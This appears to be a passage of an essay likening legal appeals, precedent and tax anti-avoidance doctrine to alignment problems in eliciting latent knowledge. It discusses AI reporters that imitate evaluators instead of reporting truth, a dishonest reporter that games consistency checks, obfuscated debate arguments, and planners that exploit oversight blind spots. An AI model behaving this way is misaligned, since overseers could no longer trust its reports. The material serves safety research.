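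Appeals can also prevent mistakes. Shavell (2006), in *The Appeals Process and Adjudicator Incentives*, supposes that the right award in a case is *d* and that an appeal costs each party *c*. Neither party will appeal unless the award is wrong by more than *c*, so a judge who wants to avoid an appeal must keep the award within *c* of *d*. If the right award is £100,000 and an appeal costs £10,000, a judge who would like to award £150,000 will award £110,000 instead. The threat of an appeal removes most of the error even though nobody appeals. Random inspections could have a similar effect, but only if inspectors examined some of the decisions.

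In this model the parties know the right award and have opposite interests, so one of them will object to any error by the judge. Where only one party can appeal, as when someone contests a decision about their social security benefits, nobody challenges a mistake in that party's favour. The owner of the SmartVault is in a similar position. If the reporter wrongly outputs that the diamond is safe, she sees no sign of the error and has no reason to complain, while the thief knows the truth but has no reason to reveal it.

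Correction by legislation is slower and less regular. Christiansen and Eskridge (2014), in *Congressional Overrides of Supreme Court Statutory Interpretation Decisions, 1967–2011*, found 286 overrides of 275 US Supreme Court decisions interpreting federal statutes. Overrides peaked in the 1990s and fell sharply after 1998. According to Law & Liberty's *Constitutional Overrides?*, Congress is usually estimated to override under 10% of the Court's statutory decisions, perhaps much less.

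Most of these overrides updated old policy rather than correcting mistakes, often years or decades after the decision and in two cases centuries after it. A smaller group restored what Congress considered the correct reading of its own law. The Civil Rights Act of 1991, for example, overrode as many as twelve decisions, most of which had weakened protection against discrimination at work. Congress was more likely to act when the Court had rejected a federal agency's interpretation, and very few overrides helped prisoners or the poor. A bad ruling is therefore more likely to last if the people it hurts have nobody in Washington to bring it to Congress's attention.

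All these methods require someone other than the judge to be able to understand the record of the case. Occasionally, evidence from outside the case also reveals a mistake, as when a DNA test shows that a jury convicted the wrong man. Such evidence is especially valuable because it can expose a mistake that the judge, the lawyers and the appeal court all made. People overseeing a superhuman predictor might have neither advantage. Its record would be a mass of numbers in an unfamiliar ontology, and a sufficiently clever theft might leave no trace that people could recognise.

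### The engineer who checks the code

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) proves what can go wrong when the evaluator has limits of this kind. In one example, an AI learns to judge whether computer code is correct. An engineer labels the training examples, and the developers hope the AI will later catch subtle faults the engineer would miss.

Let *Y* be whether the code is really correct and *D* the AI's answer. The evaluator, who is the engineer here, examines the code and makes a best guess, *g*, about *Y*. The reward is then

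*U* = 1 if *D* = *g*, and 0 otherwise.

The reward depends on *Y* only through the engineer's guess. An honest AI answers with the value of *Y* that is most probable under its own world model. Friedl and colleagues call an AI that always answers with *g* an evaluation simulator. This generalizes the human simulator, because the evaluator could also be a committee, a machine, or a person with AI assistants.

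If the evaluator always learns the truth, rewarding truth also encourages honesty. Friedl and colleagues imagine a football referee who decides whether players are offside by relying on linesmen who are right 99% of the time. After the match, a video check rewards every correct call and, like an ideal appeal court, never makes a mistake. The referee does best by making whichever call he thinks is more likely to be right, even though he will sometimes be wrong.

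Suppose the engineer regularly overlooks faults that appear only when two people use a program at once, and labels such code as correct. An honest AI answers "faulty" and loses the reward, while an evaluation simulator answers "correct" and gets it. Friedl and colleagues prove that if the evaluator makes learnable mistakes during training, every robustly capable AI is the evaluation simulator. Being "robustly capable" is demanding, because the AI must earn the highest possible reward however circumstances change. The mistakes must also follow a pattern the AI can learn. If the engineer only presses the wrong key now and then, the AI can't predict when, and honest answers may still earn the most reward.

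Evaluators make systematic mistakes. Lang and Forré cite experiments in which language models misled people with little time or expertise into overrating the models' answers and code.

Better labelling would not be enough either. If the engineer makes no mistakes during training but would make some on a kind of code missing from the training set, the honest AI and the evaluation simulator give identical answers throughout training and earn identical rewards. Friedl and colleagues prove that a training strategy indifferent between equally capable agents may produce the simulator, but not that it will.

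The second theorem follows almost immediately from the assumption of indifference, because if training can produce any of the agents with the best score, it can produce this one. Christiano and colleagues already made the same argument informally about the vault. The theorem is probably most useful for identifying what a solution has to change. Real training methods violate the indifference assumption because they favour some networks over others that score just as well, but nobody has shown that they favour the honest ones. The theorem also covers only strategies that judge an AI by its behaviour.

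Friedl and colleagues assume that the AI and its developers use the same variables, and that every question refers unambiguously to one of those variables. The difficulty they prove therefore concerns hidden facts and arises even without ontology mismatch. Mismatch makes the problem harder, because it may be unclear what an honest answer would be when a question concerns something with no counterpart in the AI's world model.

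Suppose a program crashes, and the engineer discovers the fault she overlooked. She can correct the label and retrain the AI. Both the honest AI and one that imitates the better-informed engineer will match her new label. The correction is worth making because it removes a known mistake, but she still can't tell from it which kind of AI she has.

The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describe a proposal that resembles a hierarchy of appeal courts. Developers would train a reporter on the judgements of increasingly careful evaluators, *H*(1), *H*(2) and so on up to *H*(*N*), and hope that it extrapolates to the truth. The reporter might instead learn to imitate some *H*(*M*), an evaluator slightly better than any that exist. It would then miss any tampering that *H*(*M*) would miss.

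### Predicting the court above

Human judges also have a reason to imitate their evaluators. In Shavell's model, when nobody is certain what the appeal court will find, trial judges shift from the right decision towards the one they expect the appeal court to make. If there are several levels of appeal, the highest court's preferences influence even the trial judges' decisions.

The American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes thought such predictions were all lawyers meant by law. *The Descending Trail* (1997), a lecture marking the centenary of his essay *The Path of the Law*, quotes his definition of law as "the prophecies of what the courts will do in fact". Holmes recommended looking at the law from the viewpoint of a bad man, who doesn't care about its principles and only wants to know what the courts are likely to do to him.

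On this view, a trial judge who correctly predicts the appeal court's ruling has found the law. The theory fits the highest court poorly, because its judges cannot settle a case by predicting their own decision, and Hart's example of the scorer shows that a final decision can still be mistaken. But a prediction is very close to what a father wants when he asks a lawyer whether his daughter may drive her toy car in the park. He mostly wants to know how the court would rule, because the ruling will decide whether he has to pay a fine. If the case is in the penumbra, the ruling will also help to settle what "vehicle" means.

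When the owner asks whether a thief has taken her diamond, a reporter that predicts what her evaluators will believe is failing in the way ELK is meant to prevent. The rebuilt diamond is an intermediate case. If the owner has the right to decide whether it counts as the same stone, a reporter could usefully predict what she would decide after hearing about the machine. But the human simulator predicts what she would say after watching footage that may not show the machine.

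### Two AIs before a judge

Developers could strengthen the evaluator by copying the adversarial trial. In AI debate, two AIs defend opposing answers and a human judge picks the winner. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an AI that has written a large piece of software. Its opponent alleges that one function returns the wrong value. The first AI goes through the function step by step, and the opponent disputes a single step, which relies on a library of ready-made code. The first AI cites the library's documentation, and the opponent replies that the company runs a different version. The judge then only has to check which version the company runs, without needing to understand the software as a whole.

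Debate began as a theoretical proposal, and the original proof assumed debaters with unlimited computing power. In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano tested it on physics questions with human debaters and judges, and had to repair several weaknesses. For instance, a dishonest debater could make an ambiguous claim and later choose whichever meaning suited the argument. Barnes and Christiano countered this with a form of cross-examination that no court could use. They would save a copy of the debater when it made the claim. Its opponent could later ask the copy what the claim meant, and the copy would not know how the debate had gone since.

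"Debate update: Obfuscated arguments problem" describes a dishonest debating strategy for which no remedy had been found. A debater with a false answer supports it with a claim that would probably be true if the answer were right, and has about an even chance of being true if the answer is wrong. The debater then defends that claim in the same way, and repeats the process many times. Eventually the debater is either defending something true or has collected enough false assumptions to support almost anything. The honest opponent knows that the argument fails somewhere but can't say where.

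Barnes and Christiano use a 617-digit number to illustrate the problem. The honest debater uses a standard test to prove that the number has smaller prime factors, without finding them. The dishonest debater claims that there are none below *X* and none above it. At least one of these claims must be false, but the honest debater would have to factorise the number to know which. Barnes and Christiano do not think this example would make a real debate fail, because a judge could see that factorising is much harder than running the test. In their physics debates, the honest and dishonest arguments looked much more alike than in this example.

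Spot checks don't help much. If one step in a 1,000-step argument is false, a judge who checks ten steps at random has a 1% chance of finding it. Rejecting every long argument would be unfair to honest debaters, who also need long ones. Barnes and Christiano point out that experts are often justifiably confident in answers they could not prove to a layperson in a reasonable time, because they rely on richer concepts and on experience. An honest AI whose ontology was very different from ours would have even more difficulty proving its answers to us.

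Brown-Cohen and colleagues change the rules so that the AI making a claim, the prover, bears more of the burden. The prover breaks its claim into smaller ones, and its opponent, the estimator, gives each a probability. The prover must then choose one of these probabilities and say whether it is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that point. If neither side can find a flaw, the estimator wins. In the example of the 617-digit number, the estimator could give both of the dishonest debater's claims a middling probability. A prover who couldn't factorise the number either would have no good way to show that one of those probabilities was too low.

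They prove that an honest estimator can win on average against a dishonest prover without much more computing power than the prover has. An honest prover can also win, but only with a stable argument, in which small changes to the probabilities of the parts make little difference to the conclusion. True claims that have only unstable arguments will lose. This bias toward rejecting true claims suits the vault, where approving a bad plan is worse than rejecting a good one. They revised their definition of stability after finding an error in the original proof, and these results are from the corrected version of July 2026.

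The proofs treat people's answers to the smallest questions as the standard of truth. This is reasonable for software, where looking up a version number can settle the dispute. A theft that exploited unknown physics might never break down into questions that people could answer. Christiano and colleagues thought that debate would not solve ELK even if it worked as well as anyone could hope. A judge who hears a debate is still an evaluator in Friedl and colleagues' sense, so if the debates would mislead the judge anywhere outside training, an AI may learn to predict the verdict. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) notes that safety arguments based on debate need further assumptions about training and deployment to connect winning with honesty.

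### Comparing one answer with another

Appeal courts can also notice that two judges have treated similar cases differently, even without knowing what happened in either. Christiano and colleagues suggest a similar test for reporters, which compares two predicted futures with almost the same actions and footage, one in which tampering is obvious and one in which it is not. A reporter that mentions tampering only in the obvious case is probably a human simulator.

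The Alignment Research Center's report on its ELK prize contains a more elaborate version. A thief puts a screen in front of the camera that shows a film of the untouched diamond. Raising the screen takes a second in the first attempt, and each later attempt takes half as long as the one before. By the tenth attempt, the screen goes up in about two thousandths of a second, between two frames of the video. A direct translator gives almost the same account of the ninth and tenth attempts, whereas a human simulator reports a theft nine times and then reports that the diamond is safe. Developers could penalise translators whose reports change this abruptly between nearly identical attempts.

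To do so, they need a way to tell that the world has changed only slightly. The natural measure is how much the predictor's internal state has changed, but this can mislead. If the predictor stored its knowledge as sentences, adding the word "not" would barely change its state but would greatly change what that state represented, so even an honest reporter's answers would jump.

Another prize entry resembles asking a witness hypothetical questions. The developers make the smallest change to the predictor's state that turns the reporter's answer from "the diamond is safe" to "the diamond is gone". After the predictor recalculates everything that follows, they check whether the reporter's other answers are consistent with the diamond being gone. In the Alignment Research Center's counterexample, a dishonest reporter monitors one small part of the predictor for interference. When it detects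 any, it treats the altered values as a code that describes the hypothetical and gives the answers a person would expect in that situation. The answers are therefore consistent with one another even though none comes from what the predictor has represented about the diamond.

Christiano and colleagues suspect that there is always some way for a reporter to look consistent. But they describe their argument as far from watertight, and think some consistency check might make lying so much harder to compute than telling the truth that training would favour honesty. Their counterexamples also describe reporters that could exist, which leaves open whether training would ever produce one as contrived as the reporter with the secret code.

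### Evidence from inside the model

Friedl and colleagues' theorem does not rule out training that uses a network's internal workings as well as its answers, and they recommend research on this. Christiano and colleagues had also concluded that information beyond behaviour seemed necessary. One of their ideas was to penalise a reporter for relying on things that the predictor works out late. A direct translator can answer "no" as soon as the predictor has worked out that a thief takes the diamond, but a human simulator needs the predicted footage, which comes last, to find out what the owner will see.

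A thief could defeat this penalty by first rigging the camera to keep showing a diamond, and only then deciding whether to steal the real one. Once the camera is rigged, the predictor has computed what the owner will believe, but not where the diamond will be. A reporter under pressure to answer early might answer "yes" before the diamond's location has been computed.

Tools that turn a network's internal activity into text could supply other evidence, though they also make mistakes. If developers rewarded an AI whenever such a tool classified it as honest, the tool would become part of the evaluator, and training might favour networks that the tool wrongly classified as honest. Developers could reduce this risk by using the tool only to inspect the system after training.

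In Shavell's terms, this would be monitoring rather than appeal. He generally prefers appeals because they use what the losing party knows. But the owner of the vault doesn't know when she has lost, so inspections that don't depend on her complaining may suit her better. The inspectors would have to examine plans before the AI carried them out, since discovering the mistake afterwards might not get the diamond back.

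## The pace, number and stakes of new cases

Inspecting an AI's plans before it carries them out takes time. Courts have often had decades to extend an old category to new things, as American courts did in the law on dangerous products.

### From belladonna to the Buick

In 1849 Mary Anne Thomas took what she thought was extract of dandelion and went into convulsions. A dealer, Hosea Winchester, had put belladonna, a deadly poison, in a jar labelled as dandelion. She got the jar through a local druggist, so she had no contract with Winchester. In *Winterbottom v. Wright* (1842), English judges had rejected an injured coach driver's claim for lack of such a contract, a requirement lawyers call privity. New York's highest court nevertheless held Winchester liable in 1852, because a mislabelled poison put lives in imminent danger. The court added that a careless wagon-maker would not be liable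 to a stranger who hired the wagon from its buyer.

For the next 64 years the same court worked out which other products were dangerous enough. Benjamin Cardozo reviewed the main decisions when the question reached cars, in *MacPherson v Buick Motor Co* (1916):

| Year | Product | Maker liable to someone who had not bought it? |
|---|---|---|
| 1852 | Mislabelled poison | Yes |
| 1870 | Balance wheel for a circular saw | No |
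| 1873 | Steam boiler | No |
| 1882 | Painters' scaffold | Yes |
| 1908 | Bottle of aerated water | Yes |
| 1909 | Coffee urn | Yes |
| 1916 | Car with a defective wheel | Yes |

Donald MacPherson had bought his Buick from a dealer, and it threw him out when the wooden spokes of one wheel crumbled. Cardozo held that the rule about poisons covered anything reasonably certain to endanger life if carelessly made, provided the maker knew that people other than the buyer would use it without testing it. The company knew the car would be dangerous if badly made because it could do fifty miles an hour, and knew that others would use it because it had three seats. Cardozo left open whether the company that made the wheel was liable too, since nobody had sued it. The dissenting judge thought that a broken wheel at eight miles an hour, MacPherson's speed, was no more dangerous on a car than on a carriage,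 and that any change in the law should come from the legislature.

The decision bound only the courts of New York, and even there it spread unevenly. Van Detta (2026), in *One Step Forward, Two Steps Back*, follows the state's lower appeal courts over the next thirty years and finds that they held the new rule back about as often as they helped it. Mississippi, the last state to require privity, dropped the requirement only in 1966, in *State Stove Mfg. Co. v. Hodges*. The court quoted the legal scholar William Prosser, who wrote that Cardozo's decision had found "immediate acceptance" and after some forty years had become universal American law, with Mississippi as the one possible exception.

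This familiar story may exaggerate how much the law had to change. According to *A Revisionist History of Products Liability*, state appeal courts between 1850 and 1916 mostly rejected the argument that an injured person needed a contract with the manufacturer. They allowed claims over canned meat and dyed clothing as well as poisons. If so, Cardozo was stating a rule that many courts already applied, and the neat progress from belladonna to the Buick comes partly from how he told the story. But even on this account, judges had decades of ordinary accidents to learn from, and many courts were working on the same problem at once.

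The slow pace left people with good claims uncompensated while the lower courts hesitated. But it also meant that each decision affected few people at first and that judges could see how it had worked before they extended it.

### A planner that looks for approval

MacPherson's case reached the court because a wheel broke, not because someone had searched a million wheel designs for one that would pass inspection and then collapse. The AI that runs the SmartVault does something close to that if it searches for plans that its reporter labels safe.

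Suppose an AI considers a million plans, of which 1% are safe, and the reporter is wrong about one plan in 10,000. The reporter approves 9,999 of the 10,000 safe plans and 99 of the 990,000 unsafe ones. A plan picked at random from the 10,098 approved plans therefore has about a 1% chance of being unsafe.

But the AI has no reason to pick at random. Its developers will have given it other goals, such as keeping the running costs down, and it will choose the approved plan that serves them best. Guarding a diamond takes motors, locks and electricity, whereas holding a picture of a diamond in front of a camera costs almost nothing. If the misjudged plans are mostly of the second kind, they will be among the cheapest on the list. Let *k* be how many times likelier a given misjudged plan is to come top than a given safe one. The chance that the AI chooses an unsafe plan is then

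99*k* / (99*k* + 9,999)

This is 1% when *k* = 1, the same as for a random pick, about 50% when *k* = 100, and about 91% when *k* = 1,000. The reporter is right 99.99% of the time in all three cases, which differ only in how strongly the AI's other goals favour the plans that the reporter gets wrong.

The numbers are invented, and *k* could be less than 1 if deceptive plans took more resources. Developers could hold the risk near 1% by making the AI choose at random from the approved list, but this would lose most of the benefit of searching. Even then, about seventy such choices would give the owner an even chance of going through at least one unsafe plan.

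A court's hard cases arise from what happens to people, which is mostly ordinary. A planner's search can find a hard case whenever one exists among the available plans, even on the first day. A reporter's average accuracy is therefore a poor guide to how it will do when a planner selects the plans it reports on.

### Many copies and no second attempt

In 1911 Kentucky's highest court let a woman sue the maker of a defective car. Four years later a federal appeals court rejected a similar claim against Cadillac. Cardozo could compare the two decisions and ask which was better reasoned. Disagreement between courts is a nuisance to litigants, but it also lets lawyers see that a question is unsettled.

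Disagreement among judges can reveal a mistake, but copies of one model tend to make the same mistake together. Suppose 1,000 judges each have an independent 1% chance of misjudging a certain kind of case. About ten will get it wrong, and their decisions will stand out against the other 990. If 1,000 copies of a single model with the same error rate guard 1,000 vaults and meet the same situation, there is a 99% chance that all of them get it right and a 1% chance that all of them get it wrong. The expected number of mistakes is ten in both cases, but the copies' mistakes happen all at once, and no copy disagrees. Real judges are less independent than this, since they attend similar law schools and read each other's opinions, and copies of a model can diverge when their inputs differ, but the contrast is still large.

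One advantage of copies is that developers can update them all in an afternoon once they have fixed a mistake, whereas Cardozo's rule took fifty years to reach Mississippi. Whether this makes up for the danger depends on how much damage the mistake does before anyone notices it.

Courts usually act after the harm is done, mostly by ordering somebody to pay. The payment can't restore a person's health, but the next manufacturer learns from it. This works tolerably well when an accident hurts a few people and leaves everyone else able to change the rule. It works badly when a mistake destroys something irreplaceable, and worst when it removes people's ability to correct mistakes at all. Leaving difficult questions to wiser people in the future, for instance, assumes that such people will exist and still be in charge. Courts can also forbid an act beforehand by injunction, but somebody first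 has to foresee the harm and ask for one.

### People who search for loopholes

Courts also decide hard cases that people have deliberately sought out, not only those that arise by accident. For a century, wealthy people have paid clever advisers to find transactions that meet every word of a tax statute but defeat its purpose, and the advisers keep trying until they find one that looks likely to pass.

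Evelyn Gregory owned a company that held valuable shares. If the company had handed them to her, she would have owed tax on a dividend. In 1928 she instead set up a second company, moved the shares into it under a provision that exempted business reorganisations, and dissolved it six days after creating it, which left her with the shares. She then sold them and claimed the lower tax on a capital gain. Every step matched the statute, but the US Supreme Court ruled against her in *Gregory v. Helvering* (1935) because the second company had never had any business to do, so the reorganisation existed only on paper.

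American judges developed this reasoning into several doctrines for judging a transaction by its substance rather than its form. Congress wrote one of them into the tax code in 2010. Where it applies, a transaction counts only if it both meaningfully changes the taxpayer's economic position apart from tax and has a substantial purpose other than saving tax. The penalty for failing this test can reach 40% of the unpaid tax.

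The vault could have a similar rule. A plan would count as protecting the diamond only if it did something meaningful for the diamond apart from its effect on the cameras and the reporter. Holding up a picture would fail at once. This seems to me the most useful idea tax law offers here, because nobody has to list the tricks in advance.

The record of these doctrines is mixed. In 1980 Cottage Savings, an Ohio savings bank, swapped its interests in one set of mortgages for interests in another set of equal value. Its regulator treated the two sets as substantially identical, so the bank did not have to report a loss in its accounts. But the bank claimed a loss of about $2.4 million on its taxes, and in 1991 the Supreme Court allowed it because the two sets of mortgages had different borrowers and were secured by different houses. In the late 1990s, advisers sold a scheme nicknamed Son of BOSS,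 which used offsetting options to create paper losses. The tax authorities denounced it in 2000, and by 2005 they had recovered more than $3 billion from over a thousand taxpayers. That year the accounting firm KPMG admitted to fraud over several similar shelters and agreed to pay $456 million. The authorities won, but years after the shelters were sold, and nobody knows how many schemes auditors missed.

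They also had advantages that the vault's owner would lack. Tax can be paid late, with interest, so a scheme that works for five years does limited harm. Advisers fear fines and prison. Above all, a judge can read bank records to see the substance of a transaction, and knows what a real business looks like. The owner would have to rely on the reporter to find out what a plan really does to the diamond, and the planner has been exploiting the reporter's mistakes.

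### Deciding cases in advance

Kolt and colleagues point out that real disputes test legal rules and make them more complete as precedents accumulate. American federal courts rule only on actual disputes because they may not give advisory opinions, as Caputo (2024) explains in *Rules, Cases, and Reasoning*. AI developers are under no such restriction, so they could imagine cases and ask people to decide them, to try to get the same benefit before anyone is hurt.

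Feng, Chen and colleagues (2023) describe in *Case Repositories* how to build a library of decided cases, using requests for legal advice as their example. They collected 33 questions, many from Reddit, and held six workshops with 20 legal experts. One question came from the owner of a mobile game company that sold its users' data. The experts named the features that would affect how an AI should respond, such as whether any users were children and whether advertisers also collected data. The researchers then used GPT-4 to vary the question one feature at a time. In the last step, members of the public rate five styles of response, from a refusal to a specific answer, for appropriateness and possible harm.

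The article describes a process but reports no test of whether the library improves an AI's behaviour. It treats cases as poor precedents if people have no firm view on them or if they lack important details. Leaving them out is sensible if the aim is a reliable library, but it could exclude some of the hard cases that are most needed in it. Caputo sees a related problem when a model generates examples to illustrate a principle, because the model may keep close to the core meaning of a word and seldom produce borderline examples.

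In *Case Law Grounding* (2023, published in final form in 2025), Chen and Zhang tested decisions based on precedents. Thirty-five people from three Reddit communities judged whether moderators should keep or remove comments, and 60 people from two groups, defined by their experience of toxic posts, rated posts for toxicity. For each new case, a program retrieved the 15 past cases with the most similar wording. A person or a language model marked which of them were good precedents, and the decision followed from those. Chen and Zhang compared these decisions with those of people and models using written guidelines. The table gives the gain in accuracy from using precedents, in percentage points, measured against each group's own recorded decisions.

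| Group | Gain for people | Gain for language models |
|---|---|---|
| Had seen toxic posts but not been a target | 16.7 | 23.6 |
| Had seen toxic posts and been a target | 19.1 | 20.8 |
| Coronavirus community | 23.3 | 23.9 |
| Games community | 16.0 | 32.9 |
| "Am I the Asshole" community | 3.3 (not significant) | 10.6 (not significant) |

In the first four groups, precedents helped only when they were binding. When people saw the same past cases but were free to decide as they liked, their decisions showed no statistically significant improvement over those made with guidelines. In the fifth group, it was the free decisions that improved, by 20 points. Chen and Zhang suspect that this community's tolerance of doubtful posts contributed to its different results.

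These substantial gains support the idea that decided cases can convey what a written rule leaves out. But the new cases and the precedents were random samples from the same collections of posts, so the experiment only tested whether precedents help with new cases of a familiar kind. It did not test cases unlike any before them. Feng and colleagues accept that new questions may have no close precedent and propose adding them to the library as they arrive. That suits a chatbot with a steady flow of questions better than a planner that may need to find only one gap in the library.

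Imagined cases are also useful only if their descriptions include the features that matter. Suppose a library of veterinary cases contains a thousand healthy dogs, and an AI proposes an operation that would turn a dog into its mirror image. If the description mentions only a strong heart and normal blood tests, the program will retrieve the cases of healthy dogs, people will mark them as good precedents, and the binding rule will approve the operation. A chemist at the workshop might have thought to ask about the handedness of the dog's molecules, but no expert could ask about a feature that nobody has discovered.

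People don't always need to understand the feature, though. The dog's owner only needs to hear that the dog will starve, but the library can't supply that fact if nobody has described the plan properly. A library could work well for the rebuilt diamond, because a jeweller, an insurer and a museum could decide their answers years before anyone used the machine. Doctors and legislators had far less notice when the ventilator made the meaning of "death" uncertain.

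Developers could also use the planner's search to find plans on which several reporters disagree, and ask people to judge those plans before any AI acted on them. The library would then grow where the reporters were least reliable, and faster than case law ever grew from accidents. The search would still miss plans that all the reporters misjudge in the same way.
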